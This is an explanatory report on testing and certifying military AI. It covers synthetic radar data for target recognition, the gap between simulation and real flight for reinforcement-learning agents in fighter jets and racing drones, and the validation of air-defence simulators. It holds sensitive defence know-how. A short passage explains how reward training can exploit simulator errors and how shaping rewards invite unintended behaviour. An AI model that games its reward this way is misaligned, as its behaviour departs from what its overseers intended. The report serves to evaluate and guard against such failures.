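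Generative models learn patterns from measured examples and produce new examples. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,546 radar images of four aircraft types at a Chinese airport, taken every 20 degrees around the aircraft. The model then generated images for the angles in between. *PriSAR* (2026) describes a similar experiment with images taken every 10 degrees.

Models that generate missing views of an aircraft rely on those views following the same patterns as the known ones. The National Academies' 2023 chapter *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* warns that generated images can look realistic and still be wrong, and that the models tend to produce typical examples and may leave out rare ones. They are therefore a reasonable way to fill the gap between two known views of an aircraft, but a poor source of data on aircraft nobody has measured.

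### SAMPLE and the 95 per cent result

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the best-known test of synthetic training data in 2019, pairing measured images of ten military vehicles with simulated copies. The measured images come from MSTAR, a 1990s collection that is still the field's main benchmark.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers matched their 3D models to photographs of the actual vehicles, down to small hatches, because the radar's wavelength was only about 3 centimetres. They wanted to remove the ordinary differences between simulated and measured images so that researchers could study those that remained. They still had to assume flat, empty ground and vehicles without dents or dirt. A network trained only on the simulated images suffered a "dramatic performance hit" on the measured ones.

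Part of the trouble was the texture of the simulated ground, which is a uniform rough surface. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that its speckle (the graininess of radar images) and clutter brightness differ noticeably from those in the measured data.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, seemed to have largely closed the gap between simulated and measured radar images. An ordinary network trained only on simulated images correctly identified 64 per cent of measured ones. Adding random noise to the training images, switching off parts of the network at random and making the labels less absolute raised this to 91 per cent. Averaging the answers of several networks brought the best results to almost 95 per cent.

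But measured images had influenced the result, because they were used to choose how much noise to add. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) followed the same approach. Without noise, none of its 50 networks scored above 26 per cent. With the best noise level, they scored between 73 and 92 per cent, but a developer with no measured images could not have chosen that level in this way. The scores varied even though the networks differed only in their random starting values, so a certifier should approve a particular trained network rather than the method used to train it.

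The match between the simulated and measured vehicles also made the test easier. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, pointed out that SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing what the vehicle is. The images also covered only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle. The team undid the alignment and added other versions of two of the vehicles, a tank and an infantry fighting vehicle. The earlier methods then scored at most 49 per cent, or at most 66 per cent when the team also shifted the training images at random.

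The next training set was made using MOCEM, another French simulator, with 3D models from the internet. The models had ordinary errors: a fuel barrel was too high, a turret pointed the wrong way, and a truck was 40 centimetres too long. The method that had scored 91 per cent on SAMPLE now scored 20 per cent, when guessing would give about 10 per cent. Training had gone smoothly, with no sign of the problem.

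### Where the gap stands now

The team stopped trying to match reality exactly and instead randomly varied the background, noise, resolution and position in each training image, hoping that the range would cover real conditions. They also altered each image slightly in the way most likely to make the network misidentify it. Together these steps brought accuracy to 75 per cent, and later work has raised it further.

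| Year | Synthetic training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM | 75% |
| 2025 | MOCEM, with finer image processing | 81% |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 88% |
| 2026 | Salsa, with nine kinds of ground | 87% |

The 2025 figures come from *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). The study used the same 3D models and learning method with both simulators, so the choice of simulator alone changed the result by almost six points.

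The ground also affects accuracy, because radar waves bounce between it and the vehicle. When Camus and colleagues left these bounces out in 2026, accuracy was 78 per cent. It was 79 per cent with perfectly flat ground and between 82 and 86 per cent with rough ground, depending on the kind of roughness.

These results call for some caution because the company that makes both simulators ran the studies, with French defence ministry funding, and has tested its methods against the same MSTAR images since at least 2022. Repeatedly keeping the changes that raise the score gradually fits a method to its test. The best evidence against this concern comes from a trial in which the people who made the images and trained the networks had never seen the measured test data, which came from a different radar and showed different targets. The 2025 paper gives no figures for that trial but reports "similar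 results", so most of the improvement is probably real.

The averages still obscure large differences between vehicles. The 2022 average of 75 per cent included 96 per cent for a self-propelled howitzer and 48 per cent for a scout car. In the best 2025 result, the network mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s. Counting both as "tanks" raises the overall score from 88 to 92 per cent. That may be fair if both belong to the enemy, but confusing a friendly vehicle with an enemy one lowers the average no more than confusing two enemy tanks. A certifier needs a full table of how often the recogniser mistakes each type of object for another, broken down by viewing angle, ground and weather.

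### When the background gives the answer away

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score about 99 per cent, but that figure is inflated and makes 88 per cent look worse than it is. The same vehicles stood in the same places when the training and test images were taken, so a network can identify a vehicle by the patch of grass it stood on.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much vehicle recognition relies on the background by blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 pixel image, which removed the vehicle. A network trained and tested on the remaining border of clutter still identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, the figure was 63 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

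A network that scored 97 per cent on held-out images from its training scenes scored 23 per cent on images from new scenes. Hiding everything outside a square around the vehicle raised the score only to 31 per cent, so the distant background explains a small part of the loss. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, which left some nearby ground visible, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that ground from the effect of the vehicle.

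A larger model relied more on the background, although its headline score did not show this. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network's 99 per cent on MSTAR, but with the vehicle removed from the images it scored 79 per cent against the ordinary network's 73. Certifiers can ask for the same test on any recogniser, since it needs no new data. If accuracy stays high without the target, a high score on the original images is weak evidence that the system recognises the target itself.

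Networks trained on measured data can also be less accurate on a new version of a familiar vehicle. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on others. Accuracy on T-72s fell from 93 to 72 per cent. Training on their synthetic images gave 77 per cent, but with a different network, which may account for some of the improvement.

### What synthetic data does better

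It is hard to photograph real tanks on every kind of ground, but the developer of a synthetic dataset can place every vehicle on every kind, so that the ground gives no information about the vehicle's class. This works only if the classes do not differ in some other irrelevant way. A developer who downloads one 3D model for each vehicle may end up with a finely detailed tank and a crude truck, and a network could learn to tell them apart by the quality of the modelling.

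Synthetic examples also come with exact labels, so nobody has to identify the objects afterwards. They can show a vehicle from all sides at half-degree intervals, or in conditions that might occur at a test range once in ten years.

*Synthetic Data* (Compton and Dretzka, 2025), written by a contractor and an official in the Pentagon's AI office, argues for synthetic data mainly as a way to cover rare cases. It also mentions synthetic datasets reaching "up to 95% accuracy" relative to measured ones in specific applications, but a certifier can't use such a figure without a task and a test set. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, is more balanced. It recommends physics-based synthetic data for rare targets and extreme environments, but says the field should still prioritize collecting good measured data.

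Synthetic data can supply rare cases that developers understand well enough to model. An aircraft with a dead transponder, for example, is easy to generate. But Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false missile tracks that appeared over Kuwait in 2003.

### How much measured data, and which

Training on a mix of synthetic and measured data often works better than training on either alone. Raeker, Hill and colleagues found that high-quality synthetic images more than halved the measured data needed to reach the same accuracy, and that they helped even when measured data was plentiful. Their synthetic images corresponded to the MSTAR set, so cruder images might reduce the need for measured data by less.

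The best accuracy on MSTAR is about 88 per cent with no measured training images, and about 99 per cent with a full set from the same vehicles and field. These figures come from different networks, so they can't be plotted as a single curve of accuracy against the number of measured images. A certifier can ask the developer to produce that curve by training the same network with none, a tenth, a quarter, half and all of the available measured images, and testing each version on the same measured set. If the last measured images added still improve accuracy noticeably, the synthetic images lack something important.

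The choice of training images can matter more than their number. Shaya trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle and varied only the radar's downward angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71 per cent accuracy, while dividing the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 64 per cent.

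Filling gaps in the training images for only some classes can reduce accuracy on the others. At a gap of 45 degrees, when most vehicles had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the few without them was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no vehicle had any. The network assigned most of their images to the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

Shaya's images were all measured, but a developer could easily create the same imbalance with synthetic ones. A weapons programme is likely to model enemy missiles carefully from every direction and civil aircraft from only a few. If the effect carries over to synthetic images, the extra missile images would make the recogniser more likely to mistake an airliner seen from an unusual angle for a missile. The certifier should ask how thoroughly the developer has covered the friendly and civilian classes.

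### Why a test from the same simulator proves little

If a 3D model of a tank lacks a fuel barrel that the real tank carries, the training images will lack it too, and so will any test images made from the same model. The recogniser will pass the test, and the mistake will stay hidden until the recogniser is used on a real tank.

The 2026 Salsa study gives a rough estimate of the effect. The networks scored almost 94 per cent on synthetic test images and about 87 per cent on measured ones, so the synthetic test understated the error rate by about half, even though Camus and colleagues had generated new ground surfaces for it and distorted the images to imitate the difference between synthetic and real ones.

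Test images from a second simulator would catch only faults specific to the first. MOCEM and Salsa share their main physical approximations and, in the 2025 experiment, their 3D models, so testing one against the other would miss faults in those shared parts.

Synthetic tests are still good at finding weaknesses. Networks trained on one kind of ground lost nearly four points on synthetic images with another kind, which showed the developers what to vary. A pass is weaker evidence, because the training and test images may share the same mistakes. Simulated results can count towards approval only if the simulator is accredited, which means it has been officially judged suitable for that specific purpose.

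The final test needs measured data that was not used for training or for choosing settings. In the SAMPLE studies, the measured images were used to choose settings. Splitting one collection at random is not enough, because pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. The test images should come from other vehicles, places and days, and somebody outside the programme should hold them.

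Certifiers should also check what a developer means by "real". *GeoDiff-SAR II* refers to a "held-out real test split" for both of its datasets, but its dataset of Boeing airliners came from a simulator.

Such a test set has to be large. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a recogniser makes fewer than one error in 100 takes about 300 error-free images, by the rule of three. Showing this for each of ten classes in each of five conditions takes about 15,000 independent images. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203, all taken at nearly the same downward angle.

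### Objects the recogniser has never seen

A recogniser with ten possible labels assigns one of them to every object, including objects that fit none of them. Developers can add a check that flags unfamiliar objects, but a flag does not reliably indicate an error.

Rainey and colleagues tested such a check on four of their networks. It compared the network's internal description of each new image with those of the training images, and flagged the new image if even the closest match was too far away. They set the distance limit so that the check would flag about 1 per cent of images like those used in training.

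The check flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 48 to 92 per cent of clean simulated images, which the networks classified well, but only 16 to 32 per cent of measured images, on which the networks made more mistakes. On images from a much steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The check measured how much an image differed from the training data, not how likely the network was to misclassify it.

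Household objects are also too easy a test. A certifier should use objects that resemble the known classes but are absent from training, such as a business jet for a recogniser trained only on fighters and airliners. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the remaining public MSTAR data to SAMPLE so that researchers could test recognisers on vehicles outside the known classes.

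Recognisers that must first find objects in a camera picture can also fail by ignoring unfamiliar ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual tests obscure this failure. Ignoring a bus parked beside a tank is dangerous, as is mistaking the bus for a tank, so the certifier should have separate counts of the unfamiliar objects that the system flagged, ignored and mistook for familiar ones.

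### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Many recognisers attach a confidence to each answer, and a system may use it to decide whether to ask a person. To check it, testers sort the answers on measured data into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If group k contains nₖ of the N answers, with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, a common summary of the mismatch is

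Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

If a recogniser reports 95 per cent confidence for a group of answers but only 80 per cent of them are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that group. The summary figure is an average and can hide larger errors, so testers need to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each class and condition.

A network whose confidence is calibrated on synthetic data will tend to be overconfident in the field. The Salsa studies report only accuracy, but their results give a rough idea of how large the error could be. If a network's average confidence matched its 94 per cent accuracy on synthetic images and stayed the same on measured images, where its accuracy was 87 per cent, it would overstate its reliability by seven percentage points.

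The mix of examples can distort confidence much more than that. Developers choose how many missiles and aircraft to generate, and equal numbers are convenient for training. Suppose a recogniser labels an object a missile with 90 per cent confidence, and that figure is accurate for a test set with equal numbers of each. The odds that the object is a missile are then 9 to 1. At the 2003 base rate of about one missile to 4,600 friendly sorties, the odds for the same image become 9 to 4,600, or about a 0.2 per cent chance.

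## Decision software trained in simulation, compared with synthetic data

A recogniser labels what a sensor has detected, but it doesn't decide whether to turn, wait, query the aircraft again or fire. Developers can train software to make those decisions by letting it act in a simulator, then use it in the real world, which is called simulation-to-real transfer. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from fighter jets and racing drones rather than air defence batteries.

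### Learning by reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The software, known as an agent, receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Over many attempts, its choices shift towards those that earned more. It is not given the correct answers, as it would be if it were trained on labelled images. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average total reward in the simulator. The simulation-to-real gap is the difference between that average and the average the same policy would earn in reality.

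The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 are a good example. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams train agents to fly a simulated F-16 against another aircraft at close range. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry, which set the flight controls and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The agents fired no simulated bullets. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a 2-degree cone between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its own nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

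(3,000 − d) / 2,500

An untrained agent would hardly ever hold an opponent in such a narrow cone, so it would get no reward to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as reaching a good position behind the opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' own account, that such rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour.

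### Why the behaviour may not carry over

Simulators leave out some real-world constraints. Ryan Hefron, who managed the follow-on programme, told reporters that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Nothing in those simulations discouraged an agent from making a turn that would overload a real wing. Engineers added the structural limits before anyone flew the software.

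The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude. A real fighter has to estimate these from imperfect sensors and sometimes loses sight of the other aircraft.

Opponents are harder to simulate accurately than sensors. The organisers supplied several, including one that flew straight and level, one that followed a script and one trained by self-play against earlier copies of itself. Results against one opponent did not reliably predict results against another. In sets of 100 fights, one version of Lockheed's agent won 58 and lost 15 against one opponent, but won 38 and lost 26 against a second.

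Training by reward can amplify a simulator's errors because it favours behaviour the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 possible behaviours would each succeed 80 per cent of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The behaviour that looks best will score about 86 per cent in the simulator but still succeed only 80 per cent of the time in reality. A recogniser trained on flawed images also picks up their flaws, but its training does not select for behaviour that exploits them, as reward training does.

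The point at which a simulation ends can also matter. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes experiments in which each simulated run stopped when the aircraft reached its target, so training never covered the seconds after an intercept. In six real flights against a stationary virtual target, the aircraft flew straight through the target, and in three of them it then made an aggressive manoeuvre to find it again. A certifier should ask whether a weapon's training included what happens after an abort, or after a target turns out to be friendly.

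### Four remedies and what each assumes

With domain randomisation, developers vary the simulator's settings widely during training. For a small drone, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes varying each drag coefficient by up to 50 per cent in either direction and the control delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds. A policy that copes with the whole range should cope with a real drone whose properties lie within it. This assumes that real conditions lie within the range and that the simulator has a setting for every condition that affects performance. An air defence simulator could vary the share of broken transponders from zero to 20 per cent and still contain no ghost tracks.

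System identification fits the simulator to measurements instead. Engineers fly the real aircraft, record its movements and adjust the simulator until its predictions match. If xₜ is the aircraft's measured state at step t, aₜ the control input and f the simulator's prediction with settings θ, they choose θ to minimise

Σ |xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ, θ)|²

The method assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form and that the recorded flights include the conditions that matter. Settings fitted to gentle turns may be wrong for violent ones. For an enemy missile, there may be no recorded flights to fit.

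Developers can also keep an imperfect simulator and learn a correction from a little real data. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this for a racing drone called Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They used real flights to model the errors in the simulator's predictions of the drone's motion and in the drone's own estimate of its position, then trained Swift further with those errors included in the simulation. Such a correction is reliable only in situations similar to those recorded. Swift raced on the same track where the team had collected its data, so conditions were close to ideal for the correction.

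The fourth remedy is to let the software adapt after transfer. A flight controller might infer from the last second of movement that the aircraft is heavier than expected, and compensate. This assumes that mistakes become apparent quickly and do little harm. An aircraft drifting off course generates an error signal many times a second. But a missile battery may get no signal after rightly holding fire on a friendly jet, and if it wrongly fires, the error becomes apparent only after the missile has hit.

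Some adaptation is hard to avoid, though. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says deployed models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data. It recommends retraining them on data from those conditions and testing each new version under both old and new conditions. This avoids unsupervised changes in the field.

### From AlphaDogfight to a real F-16

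Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight finals in August 2020, and its agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Heron's agent won mainly through very accurate head-on gun attacks, which depend on knowing exactly where the other aircraft is.

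DARPA skipped a planned stage of testing the software on small drones and in December 2022 flew agents from four organisations on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 with a safety pilot who could take over. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. The adversaries and weapons in those flights were still simulated.

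Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights of the X-62A and more than 100,000 lines of changes to its flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI in these fights, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they did not have to take control in the earlier flights either. Kohler includes the dogfights in the 21 flights, but the magazine places all 21 before them.

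This was a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software, completing them without the safety pilot stepping in would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an underlying intervention rate of up to 13 per cent. In fact, the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. This flexibility makes it easy to find and fix faults, but it also means a certifier cannot treat the flights as 21 trials of one product.

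The programme mainly tested whether the agents kept to safety limits and training rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists collision avoidance, the aircraft's flight limits, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". The last two are closest to a decision to fire, but they concern where an agent may shoot, and the other aircraft's identity was never in doubt.

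Officials kept the dogfight results secret and did not quantify the gap between simulation and real flight, although Hefron confirmed that gaps remained. Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the test pilot school, said that some of the agents' behaviour had differed from what the team expected. He also said that an aircraft under machine-learning control had no route to flight certification, as reported in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

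### Flights since 2025

In late 2025 the X-62A jet flew with an AI agent designed to evade surface-to-air missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions followed by more than 100 test points in flight, and calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust" without giving a figure. The missile was simulated, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), so the flights could show that the jet turned as predicted but not that a real missile would have missed.

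The team also tried out software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. A certifier should ask for that comparison for each manoeuvre, because it would provide a measurement in place of a general claim that the agent is "robust".

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, using an infrared sensor that tracked a live T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had given the agents simulated target data, so these flights removed one of AlphaDogfight's biggest simplifications. The company does not say how many attempts failed. If none did, and the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten.

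AI agents have also moved beyond the one-of-a-kind X-62A. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced flights on a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The next programme will train agents for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots can't see the other aircraft and identification matters much more than in the dogfights. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it.

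### Drone racing

Drone racing teams publish the kind of results that the Air Force keeps secret. In 2022 the autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions using only its own camera and motion sensors, and won 15 of 25 races. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from about 39 to 79 per cent, so the races show that it was competitive but not that it was better. Kaufmann and colleagues reported that four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two the human was faster. They had not trained Swift to recover from a crash.

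Results since then have been mixed. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reports that a drone from Delft University of Technology became the first to beat human champions in an international competition, at a championship in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system. *On Your Own* (2025), from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, reports that a drone lost to a human in an arena without external sensors to help the drone. The human's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60.

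A drone from the same institute reached the final of the championship's second season in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot, beat it in a best-of-nine contest. In the deciding race, the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to the news agency Bernama. More than three years after Swift's races, a drone with a very fast lap time still lost because of this familiar weakness, which lap times would not have revealed to a certifier.

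Performance can drop even when developers choose a test site that resembles the simulation. *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports 25 flights through a forest chosen to match the simulated one as closely as possible. The drone succeeded in 80 per cent of them but flew less efficiently than in simulation.

### What flying can and cannot check

Engineers can check flight control by flying because air behaves the same way in a test as in war. If the aircraft turns less tightly than the simulator predicted, the instruments record the difference, and the next flight shows whether a correction worked. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls such flights critical for validating the difference between simulator and live flight.

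Tests with virtual targets can also separate a control fault from a sensing fault. When the fixed-wing interceptor performed badly in its first real flights, its developers could not tell whether the problem was in control or perception. They gave the controller a virtual target whose position was known exactly. The aircraft then flew much as it had in simulation, which indicated that the controller worked and that the fault was more likely in perception.

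Engineers can guard against some dangers without relying on the learned behaviour. The National Academies describe mathematical safeguards called control barrier functions, which can guarantee that a vehicle avoids an obstacle, although the techniques are difficult to scale up. These safeguards work because distance is measurable and everyone agrees what a collision is. There is no equivalent for shooting down a friendly aircraft, because the safeguard would have to recognise friendly aircraft reliably, which is the problem that remains unsolved.

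An opponent's behaviour is much harder to check than flight control. The pilot in a test flight is a colleague who follows agreed safety rules, whereas an enemy won't follow them and will look for whatever the software handles badly. Self-play produces stronger and more varied opponents than a script does, but they all learn in the same simulator and share its mistakes. Skilled human opponents who are allowed to cheat would find other weaknesses, but a good result would show only that those people failed to beat that version of the software.

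The intercepts at Edwards Air Force Base did not test whether the agent could tell a friend from an enemy, because everyone there knew that the aircraft ahead was a T-38 and the agent's job was to reach it. Another thousand successful intercepts would not test this either. Testers should fly friendly aircraft past a sensor with their transponders off. Such flights show how the system responds to a fault the testers already had in mind, but not how often that fault will occur in war.

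### The two approaches side by side

| | Synthetic sensor data | Training in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What developers simulate | What a sensor would record | A sequence of events, including how others react |
| Real data still needed | Measured examples from other objects, places and days | Flight or sensor recordings, and evidence of how opponents and friendly pilots behave |
| How the gap shows itself | More wrong labels on measured data | Different movements, delays or choices, sometimes only after an unusual event |
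| What a good real-world result proves | The recogniser labels objects like those in the test correctly | The agent achieves its goal against the opponents and conditions in the test |

Synthetic data is the better fit for classification, because a tester can count errors on measured data without letting the system act.

Simulator training suits manoeuvre best, because each movement changes what happens next and test flights can expose most of the errors. But evidence about manoeuvre is the least useful kind for certifying a Patriot-like system, because the launchers don't manoeuvre and the wrongful engagements of 2003 had nothing to do with how well the interceptors flew.

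Neither approach is enough for identification. A radar echo may show that an aircraft is an F-14, but in 1988 both Iran and the US Navy flew F-14s. The system has to determine whose aircraft it is from IFF, flight plans and reports from other units. Developers can simulate failures in all of these, but they need exercises and maintenance records to know how often the failures happen.

A simulator is useful for finding bad sequences of events, such as a launch seconds before the computer would have corrected itself. It is a poor source of the final rule for when to fire, because that rule depends on the rewards and the mix of traffic that the developer chose.

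Suppose an agent gains one point for shooting down a missile, loses ten for shooting down a friendly aircraft and scores nothing for holding fire. Its best policy is to fire whenever the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Suppose also that every missile, and one in 100 friendly aircraft, produces the same kind of track. If the simulator contains equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, 99 per cent of these tracks are missiles, so the agent learns to fire at them. At the 2003 base rate of one missile to about 4,600 friendly sorties, about 46 friendly aircraft produce this kind of track for every missile. The agent still fires, although only about 2 per cent of the tracks are missiles.

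A certifier can adjust a recogniser's confidence scores to reflect the real base rate, but the agent may output only an action, with no confidence score. In that case, its developer would have to retrain it with realistic traffic or a penalty 4,600 times larger, and both options require a good estimate of traffic in a future war.

### One air defence system in the traffic of 2003

A hypothetical new air defence system has a recogniser trained on synthetic radar tracks and an agent trained in a simulator to decide whether to wait, query the aircraft again, alert the crew or fire. The table shows which of the errors from 2003 each approach could have revealed before the war.

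| Error in 2003 | Synthetic tracks | Simulated engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Computer took a descending Tornado for a missile | Yes, with realistic approach paths and dead transponders | Yes, on the same condition |
| System could fire before the computer corrected itself | Only if the tests use whole tracks over time | Yes |
| Ghost track appeared as a missile | Only if developers modelled the interference | Only if developers modelled the interference |
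| Several stations repeated one false track | No | Yes, if the simulated stations can share an error |
| Readying a launcher fired it | No | Yes, if somebody tried the standby arrangement |
| American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar | No | Only if simulated friendly pilots can make mistakes |

Synthetic tracks would have been the cheapest way to find the Tornado error, because a developer could have generated thousands of descents at different speeds and angles, all without IFF replies. The simulator could have added timing by showing how many seconds of waiting would save a friendly aircraft and how many would let a real missile through.

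Only the simulator could have revealed the launcher error, and only if somebody had updated it during the war to include the standby arrangement and the exact order the tactical director gave. An agent trained under the old arrangement would also have had no experience of the new one.

Whether a simulator can reproduce the F-16 incident depends on how its developer models other people's behavior. In a simple simulator, friendly aircraft fly their routes and never shoot at the battery. To reproduce the attack, the developer would have had to give the simulated pilots a radar warning receiver and the ability to mistake a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one.

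Probably neither approach would have revealed the ghost tracks. A simulator that gives the agent exact positions, as AlphaDogfight's did, cannot produce a ghost, and a developer generating synthetic tracks would have had to know about the interference already to include its effects. Randomly varying the settings would not have helped unless one of them represented the effect of one radar on another. The best chance of finding the ghosts was to place several real Patriot radars as close together as they would be in war, fly ordinary jets past them with no missiles loaded, and record the data.

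## Judging whether simulated tests count as evidence

A simulator that left out radar interference would have shown no ghost tracks on Patriot, even after a million simulated engagements. Before counting simulated engagements as trials, a certifier therefore has to find out what the simulator gets right and under which conditions anyone has checked.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

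Verification checks that the developers built the model they specified. Validation checks that the model matches reality well enough for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an authority's decision to accept the model's results for that purpose.

The clock fault behind the Scud strike at Dhahran shows how a model can pass one check and fail another. If engineers had written a Patriot simulator whose specification assumed an exact clock, verification would have found no fault, because the simulated clock was exact. The simulator would also have closely matched a real battery an hour after start-up, so an authority could sensibly have accredited it for short deployments in Europe. For a battery that had run for 100 hours, it would have put the range gate nearly 700 metres from its real position.

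Calling a simulator "accredited" means little without saying for what purpose. If the Navy accredits a simulator for predicting how often a ship stops incoming missiles, that decision doesn't cover predictions of how often the ship would shoot at an airliner.

### Comparing a simulator with real trials

Validation starts by stating what the simulation is for and how much error is tolerable. For example, the purpose might be to predict, within ten percentage points, the share of single cruise missiles that a system intercepts in clear weather without jamming. If nobody sets the tolerance in advance, people will tend to accept whatever error they find.

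The testers then choose real trials for the comparison. These should cover the whole range of stated conditions, including the extremes, and exclude any that the developers used to adjust the simulator. The developers run the simulator before each real trial and give the prediction to somebody outside the programme. Otherwise, after a missile has missed, they could easily find a plausible setting that makes the simulated missile miss as well. If the target departs from its planned path, the developers can rerun the prediction with the measured path but should change nothing else.

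Suppose the testers fire at 20 targets and hit 15. The simulator predicted 17 hits, including all 15 real ones, so it overestimated the hit rate by 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for that error runs from roughly a 3-point underestimate to a 23-point overestimate. The simulator should pass only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and here the upper end is more than twice the tolerance. A tester who checked only for statistical significance might still pass the simulator, because the difference isn't significant.

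A simulation can also match a real system's overall results by accident. Suppose the real system detects 90 per cent of targets in time and hits 80 per cent of those, while the simulated system detects 80 per cent in time and hits 90 per cent of those. Both hit 72 per cent of all targets. If a new radar let both systems detect every target in time, the real one would hit 80 per cent and the simulated one 90 per cent. Testers can catch such mismatches by comparing each stage separately, from detection through classification to launch.

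The validation report should also list every condition in the safety claim for which nobody has compared the simulator with reality, because a successful simulated test in those conditions is only an unchecked prediction.

### The Navy's test bed for missile raids

The US Navy can't fire a salvo of live missiles at a crewed ship, so it relies on simulation to estimate the Probability of Raid Annihilation, the chance that a ship defeats a whole attack. A ship that stops each missile 95 per cent of the time stops all four missiles in a raid only about 81 per cent of the time, if the outcomes for each missile are independent.

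The most recent public account is in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Its chapter *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* describes a test bed that simulates attacks by anti-ship cruise missiles and aircraft. In December 2024, the office that manages the destroyers finished reviewing the test bed and recommended that the Navy's operational testers accredit it. The testers completed their simulated raids in May 2025. These raids covered more scenarios than the live firings.

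When the annual report appeared in March 2026, DOT&E was still working with the testers to ensure "the appropriate use" of the test bed. It did not report whether the testers had accepted the recommendation, or how closely the simulated raids matched the live firings. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the value of the Navy's results. The programme's own managers made the recommendation, though a separate organisation makes the decision. The American Physical Society's panel had warned against letting a weapon's buyers be among its only evaluators.

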